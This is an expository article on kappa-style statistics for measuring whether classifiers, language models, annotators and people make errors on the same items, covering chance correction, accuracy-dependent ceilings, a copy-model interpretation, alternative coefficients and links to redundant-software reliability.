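# Measuring shared errors beyond chance: kappa-style statistics for comparing classifiers, annotators and humans

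## Error overlap and the correction for chance

Kappa-style statistics measure how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Social scientists introduced them in the 1950s and 1960s to compare people who sort material into categories, such as two coders labeling the same hundred sentences. More recently, researchers in vision science and machine learning have marked two systems' answers as right or wrong and used the same arithmetic to check whether the systems make errors on the same items. The systems may be image classifiers, language models or people.

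Two systems that are both usually right will usually agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a high rate of agreement may reflect little more than their high accuracy. A kappa-style statistic subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracies alone.

### The table behind the statistic

Suppose two systems answer the same n items and someone marks every answer against a key. Each system then has a correctness vector, a list that records only a 1 for each item it got right and a 0 for each item it got wrong. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that this list does not show how many answers were possible, so a task with 1,000 image classes and a yes-or-no task both produce ones and zeros.

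Lining up the two vectors item by item sorts the items into four cells:

| | Second system right | Second system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First system right** | a | b |
| **First system wrong** | c | d |

The first system's accuracy is p₁ = (a + b)/n and the second's is p₂ = (a + c)/n. The observed overlap, (a + d)/n, is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong.

The expected overlap is what two systems with these same accuracies would show if their errors fell on items independently. Under independence both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

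expected overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Two independent systems that are each 90% accurate are expected to be both right or both wrong on 82% of items (0.81 + 0.01). The expected overlap is 50% for two systems at 50% accuracy (0.25 + 0.25) and 90.5% for two at 95%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give 81% for the 90% pair and 25% for the 50% pair. Those figures are lower bounds because they leave out the items that both systems get wrong. Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 vision models with human observers in *More Accurate, Less Human* and concluded that raw overlap "mostly restates accuracy".

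Cohen's kappa, written κ, sets the excess over chance against the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

When the inputs are correctness vectors, the result has the name error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020).

If two systems are each 90% accurate, the overlap expected by chance is 82%. An observed overlap of 88% exceeds this by 6 points out of a possible 18, so κ = 0.06/0.18 = 0.33. The table compares this pair with three others, using 100 items in each case.

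| Pair | Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Both wrong | Observed overlap | Expected overlap | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% each, independent | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 50% each, independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% each, some errors shared | 84 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |
| 50% each, many errors shared | 44 | 6 | 6 | 44 | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |

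The κ of 0.33 can also be worked out from the failure counts. Each system in that pair fails on ten items. If the failures were unrelated, the systems would be expected to share one. They share four, and could share at most ten. That is three more than expected by chance, out of a possible nine, or one third. The pair at 50% accuracy has the same raw overlap, but its κ is more than twice as high because its expected overlap by chance is much lower.

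Klein and colleagues give another interpretation of κ for two systems with equal accuracy. Suppose the second system copies the first one's result on some share of the items and answers the rest independently, at the same accuracy. They prove that κ then equals the share copied. The 90% pair therefore has the overlap one would see if one system had copied a third of its results from the other, although the same overlap can occur without any copying.

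The measure of shared errors also counts the items both systems got right. Geirhos and colleagues concede that its name "may sound imprecise at first", but defend it by arguing that accurate systems make few errors, and those few are the most informative trials. The algebra also supports the name. With the accuracies fixed, every additional joint failure forces one additional joint success, so both cells differ from expectation by the same amount (in the example, 4 joint failures against an expected 1, and 84 joint successes against an expected 81). Observed minus expected overlap is therefore twice the excess in either cell, which is twice the covariance of the two correctness vectors. Athreya and Malladi accordingly describe κ as a rescaled covariance.

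κ reaches 1 when two systems succeed and fail on exactly the same items. It is 0 when the overlap is what independence predicts, and negative when errors coincide less often than that. If both systems are perfect the formula divides zero by zero and κ has no value, which is reasonable, since there are no errors to compare. The correction also does not make κ independent of accuracy: a gap between the two accuracies puts a cap on the score.

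### Same label, same failures, same wrong answer

People use "agreement" for at least three different things, and a pair of systems can score high on one and low on another.

The oldest use of these statistics is to check whether two raters give the same label. This requires no answer key, and annotation projects rely on it to check the quality of their data. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, works through a case in which two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. Given how often each coder uses each label (the marginals), chance predicts agreement on 54, so κ is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Artstein and Poesio reason that coders who keep producing similar results have probably understood the guidelines in a similar way. Such data are reliable, but the labels can still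 be wrong because two coders can share a prejudice.

Error consistency measures whether two systems fail on the same items, so computing it requires the correct answers. Its main use so far has been to compare models with people. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) distinguishes two standards for a model of human vision: matching overall human accuracy, and predicting which individual images people get right and wrong. It calls the second "a much stricter requirement". *LAION-C* (2025), an image benchmark that includes human responses, also measures error consistency, determining which images each observer classified correctly before computing κ.

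The two uses of κ can give very different numbers on the same data. Suppose a yes-or-no task has equal numbers of yes and no items, and each system in the 90% pair from the table errs equally often in both directions. With only two labels, the systems give the same label exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so they also agree on 88% of labels. But each system answers yes half the time, so chance agreement on labels is 50%. κ is then 0.76 on labels, against 0.33 on correctness. Most of the higher figure comes from both systems being accurate. An annotation team could rightly welcome it, but it would mislead anyone who hoped the second system would catch the first one's errors.

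Correctness vectors cannot show whether two systems give the same *wrong* answer. Suppose the 90% pair answered questions with four options each. On the four items both got wrong, they could have picked the same wrong option every time or never, and error consistency would be 0.33 either way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models' answers match on questions that both got wrong. The questions it uses from HELM, a set of language-model benchmarks, each have three incorrect options, so models choosing randomly among them would match a third of the time, which is the chance baseline for this measure.

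Goel and colleagues criticize error consistency for ignoring whether two models give the same wrong answer. They use the example of two models that are always wrong in different ways, and assign the pair a perfect score of 1. The formula actually gives zero over zero in that case, as it does for two perfect systems. But their objection holds for two models that fail on the same half of the items and never choose the same wrong option, because their κ is exactly 1. Goel and colleagues' own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts different wrong answers as disagreement. The problem doesn't arise on tasks with only two possible answers, because there is only one way to be wrong.

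Shared wrong answers matter most where one system is supposed to back up another. When several models vote, a wrong answer is more likely to win if their mistakes coincide than if they are spread across different options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the items. Some of that shortfall could come from weaker models outvoting the best one, so the 87% is more direct evidence of shared mistakes, though it is not corrected for chance. Goel and colleagues raise a related concern about AI oversight, their term for using language models to grade other models or label their training data. A judge that makes the same mistake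 as the model it grades can mark a wrong answer as correct.

### Where the method came from

A kappa-like quantity goes back at least to Francis Galton in 1892, but the statistics now in use come from the study of human coders. In 1955 Scott objected to the plain percentage of agreement because it favours schemes with few categories. Two coders who pick labels at random agree on half the items when there are two labels and on a third when there are three. Artstein and Poesio add a second problem, when one label is much more common than the others. If 95% of utterances are statements, two coders who label independently at that rate will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. The calculation is the same for two systems with 95% accuracy, with "right" in place of "statement". A University of York teaching page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s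 kappa*, gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects even though their ratings are completely independent of each other.

Scott's correction, the coefficient π, and the κ that Jacob Cohen published in 1960 both use the formula given above but calculate chance agreement differently. Scott pooled the two coders' label frequencies, while Cohen kept each coder's own. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews a large family of extensions. Computational linguists adopted a coefficient of this kind after Carletta recommended it in 1996, and it soon became their standard check on annotated text. Carletta called it kappa, but it was closer to Scott's π, and the names have been confused ever since.

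The study of errors one at a time began separately, in hearing research. In a 1964 paper on the consistency of auditory detection judgments, David Green argued that psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, should aim to predict a person's response on each trial. He called this "molecular" psychophysics, as opposed to "molar" psychophysics, which uses totals and averages. He also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to compare models of perception once the models became good enough. Berg (1992), in *A profile analysis model*, later used trial-by-trial analysis of stimulus and response to estimate how much weight a listener gives to each component of a complex sound, and how much of the listener's variability is internal noise.

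Geirhos and colleagues combined these two lines of work in 2020 in a method called error consistency. They credit Green for the aim, Cohen for the coefficient, and an earlier study with Meding as first author for plotting observed against expected behaviour. Previous comparisons of people and neural networks had mostly pooled trials. Two compared individual images but pooled the human participants before computing consistency, and one of these also used a score that rose automatically with accuracy. The 2020 method keeps individual people and images separate and corrects for chance agreement. It requires both systems to see exactly the same stimuli and neither to perform perfectly or at chance level.

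### Similar errors and similar strategies

Geirhos and colleagues wanted the measure to infer mechanism from behaviour. Brains and neural networks are both hard to interpret from the inside, and two systems can reach the same accuracy using quite different strategies. But if they use the same strategy, they should fail on the same items. Similar errors are in that sense a necessary condition for similar strategies.

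Identical outputs are not sufficient to show that two systems use the same strategy, and the 2020 paper explains why with two sorting algorithms. Quicksort and Mergesort use different procedures but always return the same sorted list, so an observer who saw only the outputs could not tell them apart. In the paper's terms, they implement the same decision rule (a mapping from inputs to outputs) with different strategies.

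Low consistency is evidence against a common strategy, but high consistency leaves open whether there is one. Geirhos and colleagues made this argument, yet when they explain the scale they describe values above zero as "similar strategies". Goel and colleagues take from them the idea that mistakes can be a proxy for internal mechanisms. Both readings go further than the sorting example allows. Two systems with entirely different internal mechanisms might both fail on a photograph because it is blurred.

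The claim of necessity is also limited, because it covers only the errors that a strategy itself produces. People also make mistakes through lapses of attention. Two observers with an identical strategy and independent lapses would score below 1, and if lapses caused most of their errors, they would score close to 0. Fatigue can instead raise the score. Participants may err more towards the end of a session, so if everyone saw the images in the same order, tiredness alone would make their errors overlap more. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend a new random order for each person. Lapses have no such fix. The human-to-human ceiling, which is the average error consistency between pairs of people who saw the same images, is a more realistic reference for a model than a score of 1.

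## How unequal accuracy limits the corrected score

κ still depends on accuracy after the correction for chance, because the two accuracies also determine how large and how small the observed overlap can be. This confines κ to a range that differs from pair to pair. Two systems at 95% and 60% accuracy cannot score above about 0.15, even if the weaker system misses every item that the better one misses.

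Geirhos and colleagues describe error consistency in their main text as "disentangled from accuracy", but they write in their supplement that κ corrects for accuracy "but is not independent from it". The second statement is correct. Their evidence for disentanglement comes from simulated observers with independent errors, among whom κ showed no correlation with expected overlap (r = −0.00015). The true κ of such observers is zero at every accuracy, so this result doesn't extend to pairs that share errors. For those pairs, they accept that κ and accuracy can be correlated.

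### The largest and smallest possible overlap

Write q₁ = 1 − p₁ and q₂ = 1 − p₂ for the two error rates. Two systems cannot both be right on more items than the weaker one gets right, and they cannot both be wrong on more items than the better one gets wrong. Adding these two limits gives

largest overlap = min(p₁, p₂) + min(q₁, q₂) = 1 − |p₁ − p₂|.

One minus the expected overlap is p₁q₂ + p₂q₁, the probability that exactly one of two independent systems is right. Substituting both into the formula for κ gives its ceiling:

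largest κ = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁q₂ + p₂q₁).

On 100 items, a system with 95% accuracy fails five times and a system with 60% accuracy fails forty times. Their overlap is greatest when all five failures are among the forty. Both systems are then right on 60 items and wrong on 5, an overlap of 65%, while chance predicts 59%. The highest possible κ is therefore 0.06/0.41, or 0.146. Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 guidelines label values up to 0.20 "slight" agreement, so this pair can reach "slight" at best. Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, calls such guidelines arbitrary because they ignore the marginals.

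A given gap in accuracy lowers the ceiling on κ more when both systems are highly accurate, so two strong models with similar leaderboard scores can be unable to reach a high κ. The ceiling also equals 2/(1 + r), where r is the better system's odds of being right divided by the weaker system's odds. For a five-point gap, the ceiling is 0.90 at accuracies of 55% and 50%, 0.64 at 95% and 90%, and only 0.27 at 99% and 94%.

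There is a floor as well. Two systems that each fail on five of 100 items can fail on ten different items, but they are then still both right on the other 90. In general the overlap cannot fall below |p₁ + p₂ − 1|, and the lowest possible κ is

smallest κ = −2 min(p₁p₂, q₁q₂) / (p₁q₂ + p₂q₁).

If two systems have the same accuracy p, and p is at least 50%, the lowest possible corrected score is −(1 − p)/p. At 95% accuracy, that is −0.05/0.95, or about −0.05.

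A score of −1 is possible only when both systems are exactly 50% accurate. It requires the denominator, p₁q₂ + p₂q₁, to equal twice the smaller of p₁p₂ and q₁q₂. The denominator is at least twice the geometric mean of those two products, with equality only when the accuracies match. The geometric mean is larger than the smaller product unless the products are equal, which for matching accuracies happens only at 50%.

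| Accuracies | Expected overlap | Possible overlap | Possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% | −1 to 1 |
| 75% and 75% | 62.5% | 50% to 100% | −0.33 to 1 |
| 95% and 95% | 90.5% | 90% to 100% | −0.05 to 1 |
| 95% and 90% | 86% | 85% to 95% | −0.07 to 0.64 |
| 90% and 50% | 50% | 40% to 60% | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 95% and 60% | 59% | 55% to 65% | −0.10 to 0.15 |

Klein and colleagues write that κ can take every value from −1 to 1 "only when the accuracies of both classifiers are equal". Equal accuracy is necessary, since any gap rules out a score of 1, but the table shows that it isn't sufficient. Matching the accuracies allows κ to reach 1 but doesn't ensure that it can reach −1.

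Cohen knew that κ's lower limit depended on the marginals, but he considered the details "of primarily academic interest" because people used κ to measure agreement. Safak has since derived the minimum observed agreement for any number of categories. It is zero unless the two raters' shares for some category add up to more than one, in which case it is the excess. The lower limit matters in practice to anyone who wants two systems with different failures, for example so that one can check the other. Two systems that are each 95% accurate and never fail together complement each other as well as possible, yet their κ is −0.05, close to the 0 expected of an unrelated pair.

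Plots of κ can hide the limit set by unequal accuracies. Geirhos and colleagues also draw limits on κ in their figures, derived from the expected overlap alone. Whenever the expected overlap is 50% or more, their upper limit is 1, because some pair with equal accuracies could have that expected overlap and agree perfectly. Two systems that are each about 71% accurate have an expected overlap of 59%, the same as the pair at 95% and 60%. Both pairs therefore appear able to reach a κ of 1 on such a plot, although the pair at 95% and 60% cannot exceed 0.15.

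Unequal accuracy can also raise κ. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* proves several results showing that, among pairs of raters with the same observed agreement, those with less similar marginals generally have the higher κ. In one of its examples, observed agreement is fixed at 80%. If the marginals are read as accuracies, two systems at 70% have a κ of 0.52, while a system at 60% paired with one at 40% has a κ of 0.62. The accuracy gap lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same 80% exceeds chance by more. This is compatible with the ceiling, because a 20-point gap limits agreement to 80%. The second pair's κ is therefore already at its maximum, while the first pair's could still rise to 1.

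### When a system makes no errors

κ has no value for two perfect systems, but when exactly one system is perfect it does have one, and it is always 0. Suppose the second system gets everything right. Then the two overlap on exactly the items the first gets right, so the observed overlap is p₁. The expected overlap is p₁ × 1 + q₁ × 0, which is also p₁. The numerator vanishes whatever the first system's accuracy is. Klein and colleagues prove this and note that the same holds when one system is always wrong.

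A zero obtained this way is not evidence that the systems err independently, because one of them made no errors to compare with the other's.

Close to this edge, a single answer can change the score considerably. Suppose that on 100 items one system fails ten times and the other only once. If the second system's failure is on one of the ten items the first system fails, κ is 0.17. If it is on any other item, κ is −0.02. If the second system makes no errors, κ is 0. Klein and colleagues trace a bias in small simulated samples to these edge cases.

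### κ as a share of copied results

The reading of κ as the share of results that one system copied from another holds for equal accuracies. The copy model of Klein and colleagues, from which it comes, also shows what happens when the accuracies differ. For correctness vectors the model works like this:

1. The first system, the reference, is right on each item with probability p₁.
2. With probability c, the second system copies the reference's result on that item, right or wrong.
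3. Otherwise it produces a result of its own, independently of the reference, and is right with probability s.

The second system's overall accuracy is therefore p₂ = cp₁ + (1 − c)s. Copying moves p₂ towards the reference's accuracy, so p₂ generally differs from s.

Both systems are right if the reference is right and the second either copies it or is right by itself. That has probability p₁(c + (1 − c)s). Since (1 − c)s equals p₂ − cp₁, the expression becomes

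P(both right) = p₁(c + p₂ − cp₁) = p₁p₂ + cp₁q₁.

The first term is what chance predicts, so copying adds cp₁q₁ to the share of items that both get right. It adds the same amount to the share both get wrong. Observed minus expected overlap is then 2cp₁q₁, and dividing by one minus the expected overlap gives

κ = c × f, where f = 2p₁q₁ / (p₁q₂ + p₂q₁).

When the accuracies are equal, the numerator and denominator of f are the same, so κ = c. Klein and colleagues prove this as their first proposition and the version with f as their second, both for any number of categories.

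The mismatch factor f depends on which system is the reference. Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 items. Both are right on 74 and both are wrong on 4, while only the model is right on 21 and only the person is right on 1. The person's accuracy is 75%, the model's is 95%, and κ is 0.20. If the model copied from the person, f is 1.36 and the copied share is 15%. If the person copied from the model, f is 0.35 and the copied share is 58%. Because κ is symmetric, it can't distinguish between these two cases.

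The two shares can also be calculated directly from the table, without reference to copying. The model is right on 98.7% of the items the person got right and on 84% of those the person got wrong, a difference of 15 percentage points. The person is right on 78% of the items the model got right and on 20% of those it got wrong, a difference of 58 points. So c measures how much one system's accuracy changes depending on whether the other is right. Because the model is nearly always right, knowing whether the person was right does little to predict whether the model was, but a failure by the model is a strong sign that the person failed too.

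If the reference is right exactly half the time, f is 1 whatever the other system's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore strongly recommend that experiments comparing several models with people use conditions in which the people are right half the time. κ then equals the share of results that each model would have copied from the people. They warn that otherwise a model may be scored as less similar to people merely because it is more accurate than they are.

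The warning is sound because of the ceiling on κ, not because of f. When people are at 75%, f is 0.75 for a model at 50% and 1.36 for a model at 95%, so at the same copied share the more accurate model gets the higher κ. Keeping the reference at 50% makes κ easier to interpret, but its ceiling still depends on the accuracy mismatch. A model at 90% can have copied at most a fifth of its results from a person at 50%, because half of the copied results would be wrong and those errors alone would account for the model's entire 10% error rate. Its κ therefore cannot exceed 0.20.

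The advice also doesn't suit every task. People who are right half the time on a task with sixteen categories are doing far better than guessing, but 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no task is what guessing would give, which leaves no strategy to compare. Klein and colleagues themselves suggest aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, to avoid ceiling effects and keep participants motivated. An experimenter who follows that suggestion has to accept a mismatch factor that varies from model to model.

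### Other statistics for the same table

Many other statistics summarize the same four cells, and most of them differ from κ only in how they treat the marginals. The next table applies six of them to the same pairs. The first three pairs have the same latent correlation, 0.5. The pair at 90% accuracy with some shared errors comes from the first section and has a κ of 0.33. The last two pairs are extremes. In one, the weaker system fails on every item the better one fails on. In the other, two systems at 95% accuracy never fail on the same item.

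| Pair | Both right / only first / only second / both wrong, per 100 items | κ | φ | κ or φ over its maximum | Safak's score | Yule's Q | Latent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 33.3 / 16.7 / 16.7 / 33.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 90% | 83.2 / 6.8 / 6.8 / 3.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 95% and 60% | 59.1 / 35.9 / 0.9 / 4.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
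| 90% and 90%, some errors shared | 84 / 6 / 6 / 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 95% and 60%, failures nested | 60 / 35 / 0 / 5 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (limit) |
| 95% and 95%, no joint failures | 90 / 5 / 5 / 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −1 | −1 | −1 (limit) |

The phi correlation, φ, is the Pearson correlation between two lists of ones and zeros. Like κ, it has the covariance of the correctness vectors in its numerator, but it divides by √(p₁q₁p₂q₂), the product of their standard deviations. It also equals the geometric mean of the two copied shares, so for the person and model above, with shares of 15% and 58%, φ is 0.29.

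For correctness vectors, φ and κ are equal when the accuracies match, but φ lies further from zero when they differ, so it penalizes the gap less. Unequal accuracies still limit φ, and its maximum is 0.28 for accuracies of 95% and 60%. Geirhos and colleagues leave the correlation coefficient out of their comparison because earlier researchers had judged it unsuitable for measuring agreement.

An obvious way to correct for a ceiling is to divide the score by its maximum. *On association coefficients for 2 × 2 tables* (Warrens, 2008) proves that this gives the same result for φ and κ. Both statistics are the covariance divided by a quantity that depends only on the marginals, and that quantity cancels. The result is the covariance divided by the largest covariance the marginals allow, min(p₁q₂, p₂q₁). Psychologists who study tests call this ratio Loevinger's H. For two test questions, it equals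 1 when everyone who passes the harder question also passes the easier one.

This rescaling reveals dependence that κ hides. For the nested pair at 95% and 60% accuracy, κ is 0.15 and H is 1. If the weaker system is meant to catch the better one's mistakes, H is the more useful statistic, because it shows that the weaker system gets all of those items wrong too.

H overstates similarity. Warrens argues that it is not a logical choice for measuring agreement between raters, because raters who use the labels at different rates do not agree perfectly and should not score 1. Cohen took the same view in 1960, holding that disagreement forced by the marginals has the same bad consequences as any other disagreement. When a model is compared with people, a 35-point gap in accuracy is surely part of how they differ.

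H is also coarse. With accuracies of 95% and 60% on 100 items, two joint failures are expected by chance and five are possible, so the only non-negative values H can take are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. One more joint failure raises H by 0.33 but κ by about 0.05.

Safak's "centralized agreement score" rescales agreement both above and below chance. Above chance, the score is κ divided by the maximum the marginals allow. Below chance, it divides the shortfall from chance agreement by the largest shortfall the marginals allow, so the score always runs from −1 to 1. Warrens shows that no single linear rescaling of the observed overlap can be 0 under independence, 1 at the maximum and −1 at the minimum for all marginals. Safak avoids this problem by using two formulas. For tables with two outcomes, they are equivalent to a coefficient that Cole published in 1949 to measure how often two species occur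 together. Safak's formula for the minimum extends the idea to any number of categories.

Safak interprets the score as an "intent-to-agree". In one of the paper's examples, one rater uses a label 10% of the time and the other uses it 90% of the time. They agree on 20% of cases, the most their marginals allow, and score 1. Two raters who each use the label half the time agree on 40% of cases but score −0.2. Intent doesn't apply to correctness vectors, so for them the score can only measure how far the overlap is from chance towards its limit.

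That limit can be very close to what chance would produce. In the last row of the table, two systems with 95% accuracy share no failures. Unrelated systems that each fail on five of 100 items would also share none 77% of the time, yet Safak's score is −1, as if the two systems completely avoided each other's errors. κ is close to zero, which is more sensible in this case.

**Yule's Q** is based on the odds ratio, which is ad/bc in the counts of the four-cell table. This is the odds that the second system is right when the first is right, divided by the odds that the second is right when the first is wrong. The formula Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) converts the ratio to a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplying a whole row or column of the table by a constant does not change the odds ratio, as *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* (2019) notes. If a benchmark's designers doubled the number of items that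 the first system gets right, without changing the share of those items that the second gets right, p₁ would rise and Q would stay the same.

κ would generally change. *On the Marginal Dependency of Cohen’s κ* illustrates how κ varies with the marginals while the odds ratio stays constant. With an odds ratio of 4, which corresponds to a Q of 0.6, κ is 0.33 for two systems at 50% and 0.18 for two at 90%.

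Unequal accuracy does not cap Q below 1, so Q can be compared between pairs with different accuracies, provided one accepts the odds ratio as the right measure of dependence. However, Q goes to 1 or −1 whenever one cell is empty. The "both wrong" cell is often empty when highly accurate systems are tested on a modest number of items, and one of the mixed cells is empty when one system's errors are all shared by the other. Q also cannot be read as a share, whereas κ can when the accuracies match.

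### A fixed latent correlation

The latent correlation, which statisticians call the tetrachoric correlation, assumes that each system has a hidden score on every item. The scores follow a normal distribution across items, and a system is right whenever its score passes its threshold, so a lower threshold means higher accuracy. The latent correlation is the correlation between the two systems' scores, estimated by finding the value that would reproduce the observed table of right and wrong answers.

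Suppose that this correlation is 0.5. If two systems are each 50% accurate, their thresholds are at the middle of the distribution. Both are wrong on one third of the items, compared with the quarter expected by chance, and κ is 0.33. Raising both accuracies to 90% moves the thresholds far into the lower tail. Both systems are then wrong on 3.2% of the items, compared with an expected 1%, and κ is 0.25. At 99% accuracy, κ is only 0.12. The two accuracies are equal in each case, so neither the ceiling nor the mismatch factor explains the drop. If this account is right, κ falls as two systems improve together, even when the correlation between their hidden scores stays the same.

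This complicates the advice to compare only systems with similar accuracies. When both systems in a pair have the same accuracy, κ equals the copied share. But a κ from a pair at 50% accuracy is comparable with a κ from a pair at 99% only if copying describes how the errors arose better than hidden scores with thresholds do. Under the copy model, a constant copied share gives the same κ at every accuracy.

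With the latent correlation fixed at 0.5, Yule's Q *rises* from 0.60 at 50% accuracy to 0.71 at 90% and 0.89 at 99%. The three statistics therefore disagree about which pairs are equally dependent, and the four cells aren't enough to determine which is right. Once the number of items is fixed, the table has three free numbers, the two accuracies and the overlap. The copy model, the odds ratio and the latent correlation each combine the two accuracies with one measure of dependence, so each can exactly fit any positively associated table with no empty cells. *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement* (Agresti, 1992) surveys alternatives to assuming normal scores, including latent class models, which treat the rated items as a mixture of homogeneous groups.

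The latent correlation relies on an assumption, but it can be used to model more than two systems at once. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use it to predict how committees of language models perform. In the simplest version of their model, all members have the same accuracy p and every pair has the same latent correlation ρ. As the committee grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) rather than zero, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With members at 80% accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 12%. Making the same forecast from pairwise κ values would require a further assumption about how the errors of three or more systems combine.

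The estimate becomes unreliable when one system gives nearly every item the same answer. Li and Hai could not identify the correlation for models that approved or rejected almost everything, and many of their other estimates needed special handling at the limits. The nested pair in the table above shows why. One of its cells is empty, so the best-fitting correlation is 1, but a single item in that cell would lower it.

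None of these statistics can simply replace κ. Julious and Flight (2014), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, recommend considering κ alongside other statistics, including the plain proportion of agreement and the maximum attainable κ. For error consistency, the simplest way to do this is to publish the four counts for each pair. Readers can then see that a κ of 0.15 could not have been higher, and can compute φ, Q or a latent correlation if they prefer.

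## Shared item difficulty and the meaning of zero

The formula for expected overlap uses one accuracy per system, as if every item were equally hard. Items on real tests vary in difficulty, so two unrelated systems will still tend to fail together on the hard ones. κ can therefore be well above zero even when shared item difficulty is the only reason their errors overlap.

Suppose every system gets the easy half of the items right and flips a coin on the hard half. Two systems that flip separate coins each have 75% accuracy. They overlap on all of the easy items and half of the hard ones, so their observed overlap is 75%. The expected overlap is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, so κ = 0.125/0.375 = 0.33.

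Across 200 items, both systems are right on 125, both are wrong on 25, and each is the only one right on another 25. These counts give a κ of 0.33, which under the copy model would mean that one system had copied a third of its results from the other, although neither copied anything. κ is 0 on the hard half and undefined on the easy half, where neither system makes an error.

Real tests can be similarly lopsided. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six language models on questions about Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling based on time of birth. All six were right on 44.86% of the questions and all six were wrong on 8.19%. If they had erred independently on equally hard questions and all been right just as often, all six would have been wrong on fewer than four questions in a million. The final question set partly reflects earlier model results, so these shares may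 not hold for Bazi questions in general.

### κ as a covariance

Difficulty enters κ through the covariance. Suppose a model and a group of people answer the same items. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model is right on item i and 0 if it is wrong, and let hᵢ be the share of people who are right. The chance that the model and a randomly chosen person are both right or both wrong on that item is

mᵢhᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)(1 − hᵢ) = 1 − mᵢ − hᵢ + 2mᵢhᵢ.

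Averaging over items gives the observed overlap. The expected overlap has the same form, except that the product of the two average accuracies replaces the average of mᵢhᵢ. Everything else cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

κ = 2·Cov(m, h) / (1 − expected overlap).

The covariance is positive when the model tends to be right on the items that most people get right. κ therefore measures whether the same items are hard for the model and for people. Athreya and Malladi, who score vision models this way, call it a "difficulty-alignment" measure.

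For any two systems, the covariance has two sources. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be their probabilities of success on item i, meaning how often each would be right if it could answer the item afresh many times. Then

Cov(correctness) = Cov(u, v) + the average covariance within items.

Cov(u, v) measures shared difficulty. The within-item covariance measures any dependence that remains once the item is fixed, such as that caused by two people sharing answers. In the coin-flip example, the probabilities are 1 on half the items and 0.5 on the rest, so Cov(u, v) is 0.0625, the within-item covariance is zero, and κ is 2 × 0.0625/0.375, again 0.33. One answer per item from each system is not enough to distinguish shared difficulty from within-item dependence.

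If the two systems are equally likely to succeed on any given item, κ equals the variance of their success probability across items divided by p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. This is the share of the total variance in correctness that lies between items.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make control software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote, a method called N-version programming. The predicted gain depended on the programs failing independently.

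Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treated the teams as random draws from a population of programmers. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of that population whose program fails on x. Two teams drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

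Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability equal to the square of the mean of θ. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if all the inputs that actually occur are equally hard. Otherwise, even programs written by teams that never communicate will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts.

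Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% under independence, which gives a κ of only 0.04. The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate that independence predicts.

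When some inputs are harder than others for all programs, a majority vote can need more programs to be reliable. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many it would take for the vote to fail less than once in a billion uses, if a single program fails twice in 10,000. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently. When difficulty varied across inputs, 17 were needed, although Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ and chose a skewed distribution that seemed reasonable to them. Adding programs can even make the vote less reliable, because a larger committee is more likely to have a wrong majority on any input where more than half the population fails.

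In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

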